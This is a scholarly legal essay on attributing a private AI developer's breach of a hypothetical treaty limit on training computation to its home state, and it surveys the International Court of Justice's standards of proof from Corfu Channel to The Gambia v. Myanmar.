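# Proving that a state directed a private AI developer: evidence and standards of proof

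## What has to be proved

Under international law, a state is responsible for its own conduct but generally not for that of private companies. This matters for any agreement to limit artificial intelligence because private companies build most of the leading AI models. If a company exceeded an agreed limit, other governments would need evidence linking its government to the act before they could treat the act as that government's own.

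Suppose several states sign a treaty in which each promises not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A privately owned company in one of those states then trains a model well above the limit. Another member finds out and complains. The company's home government replies that it knew nothing about the training run and gave no orders.

No treaty with such a limit is in force. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, found no international framework that dealt with catastrophic risk from AI. The first binding AI treaty, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But there is general law that would govern the complaint. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law, wrote the standard statement of it, *Draft articles on Responsibility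 of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Courts and governments treat the articles on this subject as binding custom, and they apply to every kind of treaty unless the parties agree on special rules.

Under Article 2, the claimant must show that the conduct breaches an international obligation of the state and that it is attributable to that state. In the example, this means proving that the training run took place and exceeded the limit, and that it counts as the home state's act. The company itself cannot break the treaty, because only states are parties to it.

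Proving what the company did takes different evidence from proving that the state directed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking what large groups of AI chips have been doing, from security features inside the chips to programmes for whistleblowers. A perfect technical record of the training run would establish how much computation the company used, but would be almost no help in showing who wanted the run or who could have stopped it.

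Lawyers call the second half attribution. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this legal step from technical attribution, which traces an operation to its source, and political attribution, in which a government publicly names a culprit. Here the word always means the legal step. A state may also be responsible for its own failure to stop a company, if it had a duty to prevent the result, but that is a separate claim and needs its own proof.

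### Four routes to the state

The International Law Commission explains that international law avoids holding a state responsible for everything its nationals and registered companies do, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The Commission's articles set out a closed list of links between conduct and a state. Conduct that fits none of them is private, unless the state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee that goes further. Four of the links could matter for an AI developer. The others concern officials on loan from another state, the collapse of public authority, and rebels who win power.

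| Route | What the claimant must show | What the claimant need not show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: organs of the state | The company belongs to the state's machinery in law or in practice, or depends on the state so completely that it is a mere instrument; it acted in that capacity | That anyone ordered this training run |
| Article 5: bodies using governmental authority | The state's law gave the company public powers; the training run was a use of those powers | That the state controlled the run |
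| Article 8: instructions, direction or control | The state instructed, directed or controlled the company in carrying out this run | That the company has any public function |
| Article 11: later adoption | The state clearly acknowledged the run afterwards and took it on as its own | That the state had any part in the run at the time |

Article 4 is easy to apply to a ministry's own laboratory. A state cannot avoid it by refusing to call a body an organ when the body functions as one. But the threshold for a company outside the official structure is very high. Chen and colleagues describe it as complete dependence, with no operational autonomy. Their hypothetical example is an emergency team that includes a private cybersecurity firm and remains under the government's full authority. A developer with its own investors, customers and research plans would seldom meet the threshold. A claimant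 who met it would gain a lot, because a state is responsible for everything its organs do in an official capacity, including acts that violate their orders.

Article 5 applies when the law gives a company public powers and the company was using them at the time. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct but whose ticket sales do not. Similarly, if a developer with a legal mandate to run part of a country's surveillance or cyber defence trained an oversized model for its commercial chatbot, the mandate would not help the claimant attribute the training to the state. The size of the state's shareholding is not decisive, and a law that merely permits an activity as part of regulating it does not confer public authority.

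Article 8 is the natural basis for attributing a formally private company's conduct to a state, and any one of instructions, direction or control is enough. An instruction can be an order or just a request, and it need not be detailed. Direction suggests a continuing relationship in which the state leads the company without spelling out each step. Most of the argument has been about control.

Under the majority view, the state must have had effective control of the particular operation in which the breach occurred, and the conduct complained of must have been an integral part of that operation. Chen and colleagues describe control that lasts from the start of the operation to its end and includes the power to stop it from succeeding. Money, equipment and even a company's general dependence on the state are not enough by themselves. For a training run, the claimant would want to show, for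 example, that officials approved its scale in advance, supervised it and could have shut it down.

Direction is harder to prove when the state ordered some work, but perhaps not the act that broke the treaty. Suppose a defence ministry commissions a model without specifying its size, and the developer exceeds the treaty's limit in order to meet the specification. The International Law Commission says that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution then depends on whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the training run, however, it would remain responsible even if the developer had ignored a particular instruction. A contract for a model is therefore useful evidence, but the claimant would still need to know what the contract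 required and how closely the ministry oversaw the work.

Article 11 attributes private conduct to a state that later identifies the conduct and accepts it as its own, clearly and unequivocally. In 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. Approval alone is usually not enough. A government does not adopt a developer's training run merely by benefiting from it, or when a minister praises the new model as a national achievement. A claimant can rely on Article 11 when the evidence under Article 8 is doubtful, but a government that first denied all knowledge of the conduct is unlikely to accept it later.

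### Ownership, influence and direction

To satisfy Article 8, a claimant must prove that the state directed the particular act. Proof that the state owns part of the company, or has general influence over it through funding, regulation or personal connections, is not enough. Public argument about a company's ties to a government tends not to distinguish between ownership, influence and direction.

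The law starts by treating a company as separate from the state, even if the state created and owns it. The International Law Commission illustrates this with decisions by the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which was set up to settle claims after the Iranian revolution. In one case, the tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result. A claimant who proves that a government holds shares in an AI developer must therefore also show that the government used its shareholding to direct the training run at issue.

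An exception applies to a company that is a mere device for fraud or evasion. A shell that a government set up to train past the limit might lose the protection of its separate status. The claimant would then need evidence of why the company existed, which may be no easier to find than an order.

Influence is harder to classify, because some of it is official. When a ministry issues "guidance" to private firms, the guidance is an act of the state and may itself breach an obligation, but that does not make everything the firms do afterwards an act of the state. Chen and colleagues likewise treat encouragement, funding, the supply of tools and toleration as insufficient under Article 8. A state can also give instructions to a firm in which it owns no shares. If investigators found that the home government had no stake in the developer, they would have ruled out one possible means of influence,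 but they would still need to establish whether the government gave orders.

### Burden, standard and kinds of evidence

The International Law Commission left evidence out of its articles, so the rules on proof come mostly from courts and tribunals. The burden of proof is easily confused with the standard of proof. The burden determines who loses if a fact remains unproved, and the standard is how certain the decision-maker must be before treating the fact as established.

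The burden of proof normally lies on the side that asserts a fact, so in the example the complaining state must prove the link. Some writers on cyber operations would reverse this because, they argue, the state where an operation began has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the law has not done so. Members of the group disagree about whether the burden, in its technical sense, applies when two governments argue outside any tribunal. The Chinese members would extend its logic to such disputes, while the European members would confine it to proceedings before a third party.

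Standards of proof range from initial evidence that the other side has failed to rebut, through "more likely than not", to near certainty. The International Court of Justice requires the strongest proof for the gravest charges. The choice of standard can decide a case, because the same evidence might persuade a tribunal that the state probably directed the developer and still leave reasonable doubt.

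Evidence is direct if it shows the disputed fact itself. A written order to exceed the limit would be direct evidence of state direction, as would the testimony of an engineer who heard an official give it. Circumstantial evidence consists of other facts from which the disputed one can be inferred. For example, a state bank might have lent the company money shortly before the run, officials might have visited the data centre every week, and the finished model might have gone first to the armed forces. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but there might not be one for all of them together. Chen and colleagues note that forensic and intelligence material may support a conclusion only through inferences that build on one another. The conclusion then depends on whether each inference is sound, and whether the facts point to an order for this run or just to a close relationship between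 the state and the company.

### Why AI developers are hard cases

Many of these problems would arise with any company, but AI developers combine several of them. An unlisted company may not have to publish its shareholders, and a registered shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else, so even ownership, the first and least conclusive of the three facts, may take an investigation to establish. This report calls an AI company an opaque developer if its own public disclosures are not enough to establish its owners, its funders or its dealings with its government.

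Training is also easy to hide. A company can train a model and never release it, so checking public products would miss the violation. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres may be hidden or dispersed, and that finding one does not show what it is used for. If outsiders learn of a run only months later, the meetings and messages that led to it may be hard to reconstruct.

A developer registered in one state can rent chips that are located in a second state from a provider based in a third. Each government can then claim that another was responsible, and each may have had some power over part of the operation. The run does not become the act of the government hosting the chips just because that government could cut off the electricity. If the developer's home government ordered the run, it is still responsible even though the chips were abroad.

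Regulation can be mistaken for direction. A government that takes an AI limit seriously will probably license large training runs, require reports on them and send inspectors. The resulting record of approvals and visits can look like evidence of command, while a government that ignores what developers do leaves no such record. The claimant therefore has to separate documents showing that the state checked or permitted a run from documents showing that it wanted the run and caused it to happen. A licence to train above the limit might itself be a breach, because granting it is an act of the licensing authority, but it would not make the developer's work an act of the state.

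Research on verifying AI agreements has barely addressed this problem. The "broader challenges" for verification that Baker and colleagues listed in July 2025 include determining whether a corporate violation is government-backed and whether a cloud provider or the customer using its chips is to blame. They tentatively propose a duty to report violations. A host government or cloud provider should usually notice a violation on its territory or machines before an international inspector does, so reporting it suggests that the reported party is to blame, and staying silent suggests that the government or provider was complicit.

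Such a duty would produce evidence that does not exist now, but a government's failure to report a run is weaker evidence that it directed the run than it looks. A government may stay silent because its regulator is incompetent or because the developer deceived it. A government that did order the run might report the company once discovery seemed certain, and so appear innocent. Even a government that knowingly stayed silent would only have tolerated the run, which falls short of instructions, direction or control under Article 8. A missed report would give investigators good reason to ask what officials knew and when, but the claimant would still have to prove that those officials had directed the run.

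## How certain the International Court of Justice must be

If the AI treaty sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, about fifteen judges would decide whether a claimant's evidence was good enough to show that officials directed a training run. The Court, a United Nations body in The Hague, decides cases between states and can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They often do so through a clause in the treaty they are arguing about.

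The Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, allows the judges to ask for documents, appoint experts and refuse late evidence, but it sets no general standard of proof, the rule for how certain they must be. The closest provision is Article 53, which applies when one side does not appear. It requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the other side's claim is well founded in fact and law before ruling for it. The Court interpreted that provision in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), after the United States stopped taking part. It required the same degree of certainty as in any other case, with convincing evidence for the facts so far as the nature of the case permitted. That left open how much certainty other cases require.

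Standards of proof differ between national legal systems. English and American courts usually require a fact to be more likely than not in civil cases and proved beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Many continental European courts require the judge to be personally convinced. The Court has judges from both traditions and has never formally adopted either approach, so lawyers have had to infer its standard from the evidence it accepted or rejected in particular cases.

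### Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 people died. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 mines from the same waters. The United Kingdom sued Albania but had no direct evidence of who had laid the mines.

One of Britain's arguments was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers in the port of Šibenik. He said the ships left a few days before the explosions and came back shortly afterwards. Britain added that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with mines of this German type and was Albania's close military and political ally.

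The Court rejected the argument in its 1949 judgment. Kovacic's own observations did not prove that the ships had laid mines off the Albanian coast, and what other people had told him was only allegation. Britain had not established that Yugoslavia owned any mines of that type. The judges also held that a treaty of alliance between two states, however close their ties, did not show that they had taken part together in a criminal act. They described the accusation as "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State" and found that the evidence did not reach the certainty such a charge required. In later judgments, the Court traces its highest standard of proof to this passage.

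Nobody ever proved who laid the mines, but Albania still lost the case by 11 votes to 5. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the minefield, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

Evidence about an AI developer could easily fall short in the same way. Suppose an engineer saw a ministry's trucks deliver chips to the company a week before the prohibited training run. Like Kovacic, the engineer would be reporting a real event one or two steps removed from the disputed fact. The delivery would not show what the ministry expected the company to do with the chips. A long record of friendly dealings between the company and the government would not prove this either, if the Court treated that record as it treated the alliance between Albania and Yugoslavia.

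### Oil Platforms

In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court found physical evidence insufficient. The United States Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, and Iran sued. The United States said it had acted in self-defence, first after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and then after a mine badly damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. To rely on self-defence, it had to prove that Iran was responsible for the attacks.

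Both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time. The main American evidence was that other mines moored in the same area carried serial numbers matching known Iranian mines, including some that American forces had found aboard an Iranian vessel, the *Iran Ajr*. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". For the missile, the United States offered satellite images of launch sites in territory held by Iran and Kuwaiti military testimony about the missile's path. The Court found that this was not sufficient either, and the self-defence argument failed. (Iran's own claim failed too, for reasons to do with the commercial treaty on which it had based the case.)

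A serial number can connect an object to a state without showing who used it on a particular day. If investigators traced a batch of AI chips in the developer's data centre to a government purchase, they would have good evidence of state support, but they would still need to show that officials had directed the run.

The Court did not call the American allegation one of exceptional gravity or name the standard of proof it was applying. The judgment is therefore hard to use as a guide when preparing a case. It shows that matching serial numbers were not enough, but not how much more evidence the judges would have needed.

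### Bosnia v. Serbia

The Court was more explicit four years later, in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica. The Court accepted that this was genocide, and the main dispute was whether the government in Belgrade was responsible. Bosnia showed that Belgrade had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with money and equipment and had paid many of its officers. But the Court found that the army was not an organ of Serbia, and that the evidence did not establish that Belgrade had ordered the massacre or had effective control over it.

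Under paragraph 209 of the judgment, charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive". The Court must be fully convinced that the genocide, or a related act such as complicity, has been clearly established, and the same standard applies to proof that the act is attributable to the state. In paragraph 210, the Court required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for Bosnia's other claims that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible.

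| Claim against Serbia | Standard of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It committed genocide, through forces whose acts counted as its own | Fully conclusive evidence | Rejected, 13–2 |
| It was complicit in genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | Rejected, 11–4 |
| It failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica | High certainty, matched to the seriousness of the allegation | Upheld, 12–3 |
| It failed to punish the genocide, including by not handing over General Ratko Mladić for trial | High certainty, matched to the seriousness of the allegation | Upheld, 14–1 |

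For an opaque developer, the sentence on attribution is probably the most important in the judgment. For the gravest charges, paragraph 209 requires a claimant to prove the government's connection to the prohibited act to the same very high standard as the act itself, rather than on a balance of probabilities. The rule is justified because the accused state is responsible for the crime only if that connection exists. But it also applies the highest standard to the part of the case where the evidence is usually weakest.

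Bosnia won on prevention and lost on commission partly because the two claims required different facts, not just different standards of proof. To show that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, Bosnia needed to prove that Belgrade had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, was aware of a serious risk of genocide and did not use its influence to stop it. This claim could succeed even if Belgrade had given no order. The outcome would probably have been the same if the Court had applied one high standard to both claims.

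The Court used the 2007 standard again in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), in which each state accused the other of genocide during the wars of the 1990s. Both claims failed. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that applicants met the standard for genocide only once in the two cases, for Srebrenica. Even there, they did not connect the crime to the state they were suing.

Martin also separates three questions that critics of the standard tend to treat as one: how certain the judges must be, when they may infer intent from a pattern of conduct, and what "intent" means. An AI treaty would probably avoid the third question, though the other two would remain. Unless the treaty makes purpose part of the breach, a claimant alleging that a state breached a limit on computation would not have to prove why the government wanted the model.

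### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the Court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), it held by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar's security forces had killed, raped and driven out members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, with intent to destroy a substantial part of the group. The forces called their campaign in northern Rakhine State "clearance operations". *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide based on the judgment and the main dissent, reports findings that at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed.

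The Gambia had no document ordering the destruction of the Rohingya. Myanmar said its forces had been fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks took place, but found that much of what the forces did was inconsistent with counter-insurgency. David Allen Green (2026), in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, picks out two of the findings that made Myanmar's explanation implausible. Soldiers systematically shot at people who were running away. The authorities also replaced Rohingya villages with permanent structures, including bases for the security forces, and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle on the land.

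The judges also heard live testimony at the hearings in January 2026. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in the country. The burden of proof lay on The Gambia throughout. According to an article on the legal website Just Security, the Court would not have had to accept the claims even if Myanmar had produced no evidence. It would have asked only whether The Gambia's own evidence left it "fully convinced". Philippe Sands, one of The Gambia's lawyers, used those two words when he put the question to the judges at the end of the hearings, Courthouse News reported.

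The Court dealt with the standard of proof only in paragraph 80 of its 646-paragraph judgment on whether Myanmar had committed genocide. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic analysed that paragraph in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!. The Court repeated that genocide requires fully conclusive evidence and that the certainty needed depends on how serious the allegation is. Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to change their approach, but they declined. She was still one of the nine judges who found that Myanmar had committed genocide, so the finding did not depend on the change she wanted.

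Myanmar had argued that the standard was in effect the criminal one, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Milanovic thinks this is right for practical purposes, and that the Court avoided the phrase in its earlier genocide cases only because it belongs to criminal trials. Unlike Charlesworth, he thinks the standard would apply equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity, and he notes that the Court has never confined it to genocide.

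The standard made some difference to the result. The Gambia had alleged four kinds of genocidal act, and the Court held that one of them, imposing measures to prevent births within the group, had not been conclusively proved. But the judges disagreed mainly about how to apply the standard, which all fifteen accepted or were at least prepared to work with. When the Court has to infer intent from conduct, it asks whether that intent is the only reasonable inference. The six judges in the minority had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the evidence.

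The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the words of the earlier cases while taking a much more flexible approach to the evidence. In his first reaction, *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Milanovic wrote that the majority's fidelity to those cases was "at times skin-deep". In the longer analysis, written after he had studied the opinions, he concluded that the criticism was partly valid as a description of the majority's approach, but that the approach was legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical, arguing that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, wants courts to test each alternative explanation by asking whether the evidence supports it, and then whether it excludes genocidal intent, since a government can intend both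 to expel a group and to destroy it.

None of this tested proof of state direction over a private body. Myanmar's army was an organ of the state, so its conduct counted as Myanmar's under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles. The Gambia could attribute the killings to Myanmar without proving that the government had ordered the soldiers to carry them out, and the judgment has long sections on intent but no heading on attribution. Civilians joined some of the attacks, and the Court held that Myanmar breached its own duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain them. It also found, by 14 votes to 1, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

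*Bosnia v. Serbia* therefore remains the closer precedent for an AI developer. A claimant could argue that judges who were willing in 2026 to infer intent from a broad pattern of conduct should be equally willing to infer direction from a pattern of meetings, loans and deliveries. That argument is reasonable, but the Court has not accepted it. The inferences also differ, because the judges in the Myanmar case knew whose forces had acted and had to decide what those forces intended, while in a case about a private developer they would have to decide whether the state was acting at all.

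### Is the standard consistent?

Some of the Court's own judges have criticized its reluctance to name a standard of proof. In a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that her colleagues had found the American evidence insufficient without saying how much would have been enough. She wrote that the parties had little to tell them what would satisfy the Court, beyond a general agreement that graver charges need stronger evidence. Judge Thomas Buergenthal made a similar complaint in the same case.

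In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* (2009), the legal scholar James Green compared the Court's decisions on self-defence and concluded that its standard of proof had varied from one decision to another. He argued that the Court should consistently require clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a balance of probabilities and less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

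The Court's wording does little to clarify the standard. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute about pollution of the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the judges found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to take proper care. If "conclusive" refers to the highest standard, it is odd to find it in an environmental case, where the allegations were not comparable to genocide. The judges most likely meant only that Argentina had not proved its point, but a government reading the judgment for guidance could not be sure.

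The Court's practice of not setting a single standard of proof can reasonably be defended. It hears disputes about borders, fisheries, pollution and mass killing, and a standard that suited one might be badly wrong for another. Different issues within one dispute can also call for different standards. When the Court fixed the compensation that Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022, it accepted more flexible proof of the damage than it had required for responsibility, partly because war had destroyed much of the evidence. The judges also come from different legal systems and may find it easier to agree that a fact is proved than to agree on how to define proof.

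Another defence of the high standard is that states choose whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and are more likely to accept it if they trust the judges not to condemn them on thin evidence. Martin recounts that shortly before the Myanmar judgment, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, publicly warned the Court against lowering the threshold for genocide and argued that a weaker standard could be used against the United States and its allies. The states with the largest AI developers would presumably have the same worry about an AI treaty, and a treaty without them would achieve very little.

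A high standard also has drawbacks. In May 2026, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris described the Court's rules of evidence as structurally designed to make findings of genocide rare, though the Court made such a finding six months later. That finding shows that an applicant can meet the standard, but not that the standard has become easier to predict. Milanovic notes that the Court could rely on a criminal tribunal's judgments in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, while in Myanmar's case it relied mainly on UN investigators. He also observes that the judges who had sat on the earlier cases were among the dissenters. In his view, people can reasonably disagree about whether those cases would have ended differently under the 2026 approach.

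Higgins was right that parties need to know the standard in advance. A government that suspects a breach of an AI limit has to decide what evidence to collect, which sources to expose and whether to sue. Yet a clearly stated standard would help less than her criticism suggests. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* the Court stated its standard, but the judges still divided 9 to 6 over what the same evidence proved. The Court followed its one paragraph on the standard with 96 on intent, and its findings on intent decided the case.

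### Would breaking an AI limit be exceptionally grave?

No court has had to decide how serious it is to allege that a government ordered a company to exceed a limit on AI training. The answer would determine whether the claimant needed fully conclusive evidence or the somewhat lower level of certainty described in paragraph 210.

*Corfu Channel* is the accused state's best precedent for demanding the highest standard of proof. The accusation in that case was of secretly laying mines, which shows that a charge can be exceptionally grave without involving genocide. A government accused of promising to respect a limit, secretly telling a company to break it and then lying to its treaty partners would also be accused of deliberate bad faith.

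The treaty's purpose would support the same conclusion. States would presumably accept a limit because they feared that more powerful models could cause a catastrophe, the kind of risk Druzin and colleagues had in mind when they looked for international rules. The treaty's preamble might well say so. A claimant that cited this danger to show why the breach mattered could hardly argue that its accusation was an ordinary one.

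A mistaken finding could also do a lot of damage. Under the general law of state responsibility, an injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the state that wronged it. If the Court wrongly blamed a government for a company's training run, other members might respond by exceeding the treaty's limit themselves, and the treaty could collapse.

The claimant would reply that people had already been killed in *Corfu Channel* and the genocide cases, whereas a training run may harm nobody. Limits of this kind normally include a margin of safety, so a run slightly above the limit would not be a catastrophe. The prohibition of genocide also binds every state and allows no exceptions, while a limit on computation would bind only the states that had agreed to it, and they could change it at their next meeting.

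It could add that the comparison with criminal law is misleading. Criminal courts require near certainty because a wrongly convicted person may go to prison, whereas a state that loses before the Court has to stop what it is doing and perhaps pay compensation. And if the standard rises with the danger, the most dangerous breaches become the hardest to prove, although these are the ones the other members most need to catch. This last point is a strong objection to the Court's whole approach, but it is unlikely to persuade the Court, because it applies equally to genocide, and the judges kept the standard for genocide in 2026.

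The Court would probably set the standard of proof according to the particular allegation rather than apply the same standard to every breach of the treaty. Suppose the claimant says that a ministry told a company to finish a commercial model even though it would exceed the limit by a tenth. This accusation is serious but resembles other treaty violations, so a level of certainty matched to its seriousness should be enough. If the claimant says instead that the head of government ordered a secret run at a hundred times the limit to build a weapon, the accused state would have a strong case for requiring fully conclusive evidence. Under the reasoning of paragraph 209, that standard would then apply to the order as well as to the run.

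This gives claimants a reason to accuse the other government only of what they need to. Bosnia and The Gambia had little choice, because the Court's jurisdiction in their cases came from the Genocide Convention and did not extend to war crimes or other violations. Under an AI treaty with a broader clause, a claimant could allege that the state had directed the run, leave out any claim about weapons or motives, and add a separate claim that the state had failed to supervise the company. The claimant would lose some of the political effect of the graver charge. The treaty's drafters could also avoid the argument by writing a standard of proof into the text.

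Winning the argument about gravity might not help the claimant much. Paragraph 210 still requires a high level of certainty, and in *Oil Platforms* the matching serial numbers were not enough even though the Court never mentioned exceptional gravity. Under either standard, a state loan, regular official visits and early delivery of the model to the armed forces would probably not be enough without evidence connecting the officials to the decision to exceed the limit.

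## When the accused state holds the evidence

Any document showing that officials ordered a prohibited training run is probably in a ministry's files or on the company's servers. Both are inside the accused state, and the International Court of Justice cannot search them. The Court can ask for documents, but its Statute sets no penalty for a government that refuses. A claimant therefore needs to know what the judges will conclude if the state does not produce the document.

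### Who has to prove what

The claimant normally has to prove its case even if the other side has the records. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, Croatia argued that Serbia was in the best position to explain what had happened in territory under its control, but the Court refused to reverse the burden of proof. It has said that a respondent should provide useful evidence in its possession, but that failing to do so does not shift the burden to the respondent.

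The Court eased the rule in *Diallo* (2010) because the claimant, Guinea, was alleging that something had not happened. Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 32 years when its government expelled him in 1996. Guinea complained, among other things, that the officials who arrested him had not told him he could ask his consulate for help. The Court held that a claimant cannot generally be expected to prove such an omission, because an authority that followed the proper procedure can usually produce a record of it. Congo said its officials had informed Diallo orally, but it had no evidence of this, so the Court ruled against it on this point.

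The judges recognised limits to this, noting that some duties do not generate paperwork and that the passage of time matters. Guinea still had to prove what officials had actively done to Diallo, and its allegations of mistreatment and death threats in detention failed for lack of evidence.

*Diallo* would help a claimant who alleged that a government had neglected its duties under an AI treaty. If the treaty required officials to review every large training run in advance, a real review would leave a file, and a government that could not produce one would struggle to show that the review had taken place. *Diallo* would help much less in proving state direction. An order is something officials did, so the claimant would have to prove that they gave it, rather than the government having to prove that they did not.

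### The tactical need to answer

A government with no legal burden of proof may still be unwise to say nothing. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), written during the hearings in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, distinguishes the legal burden, which never leaves the claimant, from what some scholars call the tactical burden. This is the practical pressure on a respondent to answer once the claimant has produced evidence that might persuade the judges if left unchallenged. The respondent can attack that evidence, offer its own or propose another explanation. If it does none of these, the judges are more likely to find that the claimant has proved its case.

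Myanmar treated this pressure as an unlawful reversal of the burden of proof. It complained that The Gambia's "indicators" of genocidal intent, such as extreme brutality, created a presumption that Myanmar had to overturn. It also objected to having to suggest other explanations for its conduct and to disprove UN reports that quoted anonymous witnesses. Just Security rejects all three complaints. The indicators were simply evidence, and the Court would have examined the UN reports itself even if Myanmar had not contested them.

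The risk a government takes by staying silent depends on how strong the claimant's case already is. Suppose the claimant has authentic messages in which an official discusses the size of the prohibited model with the developer's engineers. The developer's home government would be taking a serious risk if it did not explain them, which it could do by producing a licence for a smaller run or showing that the company had lied to its regulator. If the claimant has only evidence of a government grant to the developer and a photograph of a minister at the data centre, the government can stay silent at little risk.

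### The inference rule in Corfu Channel

The Court's main rule for evidence inside another state's territory comes from *Corfu Channel*, where Britain could not prove who had laid the mines and argued instead that Albania must have known about them. The judges reasoned in four steps:

1. A state may have to explain an unlawful act that took place on its territory or in its waters. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and up to a point it may have to say what inquiries it has made.
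2. Control of the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew about the act or who committed it. Nor does it shift the burden of proof.
3. Because this exclusive control often prevents the injured state from obtaining direct proof, that state may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".
4. The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. They carry special weight when they rest on a series of connected facts that lead logically to a single conclusion.

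The rule lets the claimant rely more on indirect evidence, but it does not lower the standard of proof, although commentators sometimes cite it as though it did. The evidence must still leave the judges with no reasonable doubt.

The Court then applied the rule to two groups of facts, the first of which concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. Yet after the explosions it did not announce that there were mines in its waters or open an inquiry, although Greece immediately set up a commission. The judges thought this behaviour was hard to reconcile with ignorance of the minelaying, but made sense if Albania knew about it and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

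The second group concerned what lookouts could have seen from the shore. The Court sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to run a test at night. They reported that lookouts keeping a normal watch with binoculars in ordinary weather must have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

Investigators could build a similar case about a large training run. The state electricity company might have approved a large new power connection for the data centre. The developer might have had to report its chips to a regulator, and engineers could test whether the regulator's monitoring system would have detected a run of that size. If the government also declined to investigate after other states complained, the judges might infer that it had known about the run.

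In 1949, this reasoning established only knowledge. A claimant who used the same method against an AI developer's home government could support a claim that it had breached a duty to prevent the run, but would need further facts to show that the government had ordered it.

The rule is also harder to use if the developer rented its chips abroad, because the home government would not have exclusive control over the site. The claimant could ask the host state for electricity records and access to the site, but records of the company's meetings with officials would probably still be in the home state. The claimant could argue that a government able to compel a company to hand over its files has the same kind of control over them as Albania had over its waters, but the Court has not decided this.

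### Refusals to produce documents

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a decision-maker draws against a party because the party withholds evidence it controls. The usual reasoning is that the party would have produced the evidence if it had been helpful. Article 49 of the Court's Statute allows the judges to call for any document and requires them to take "formal note" of a refusal, but it does not specify what follows from that note.

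Britain refused such a request in *Corfu Channel*. Albania argued that the British warships that struck the mines were on a political mission, which made their passage unlawful. The Court asked for the ships' naval orders (XCU). Britain pleaded naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The Court decided it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events suggested. It looked at how the ships had behaved and found their passage lawful.

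*Bosnia v. Serbia* is closer to the problem of an opaque developer, because the withheld evidence might have dealt with attribution. Serbia produced records of wartime meetings of the Supreme Defence Council, the body in charge of the Yugoslav army, but blacked out sections, saying that they were military secrets and that releasing them would harm national security. Bosnia asked the Court to order full copies and argued that Serbia's refusal to provide them should reverse the burden of proof, especially on whether the genocide was attributable to Serbia.

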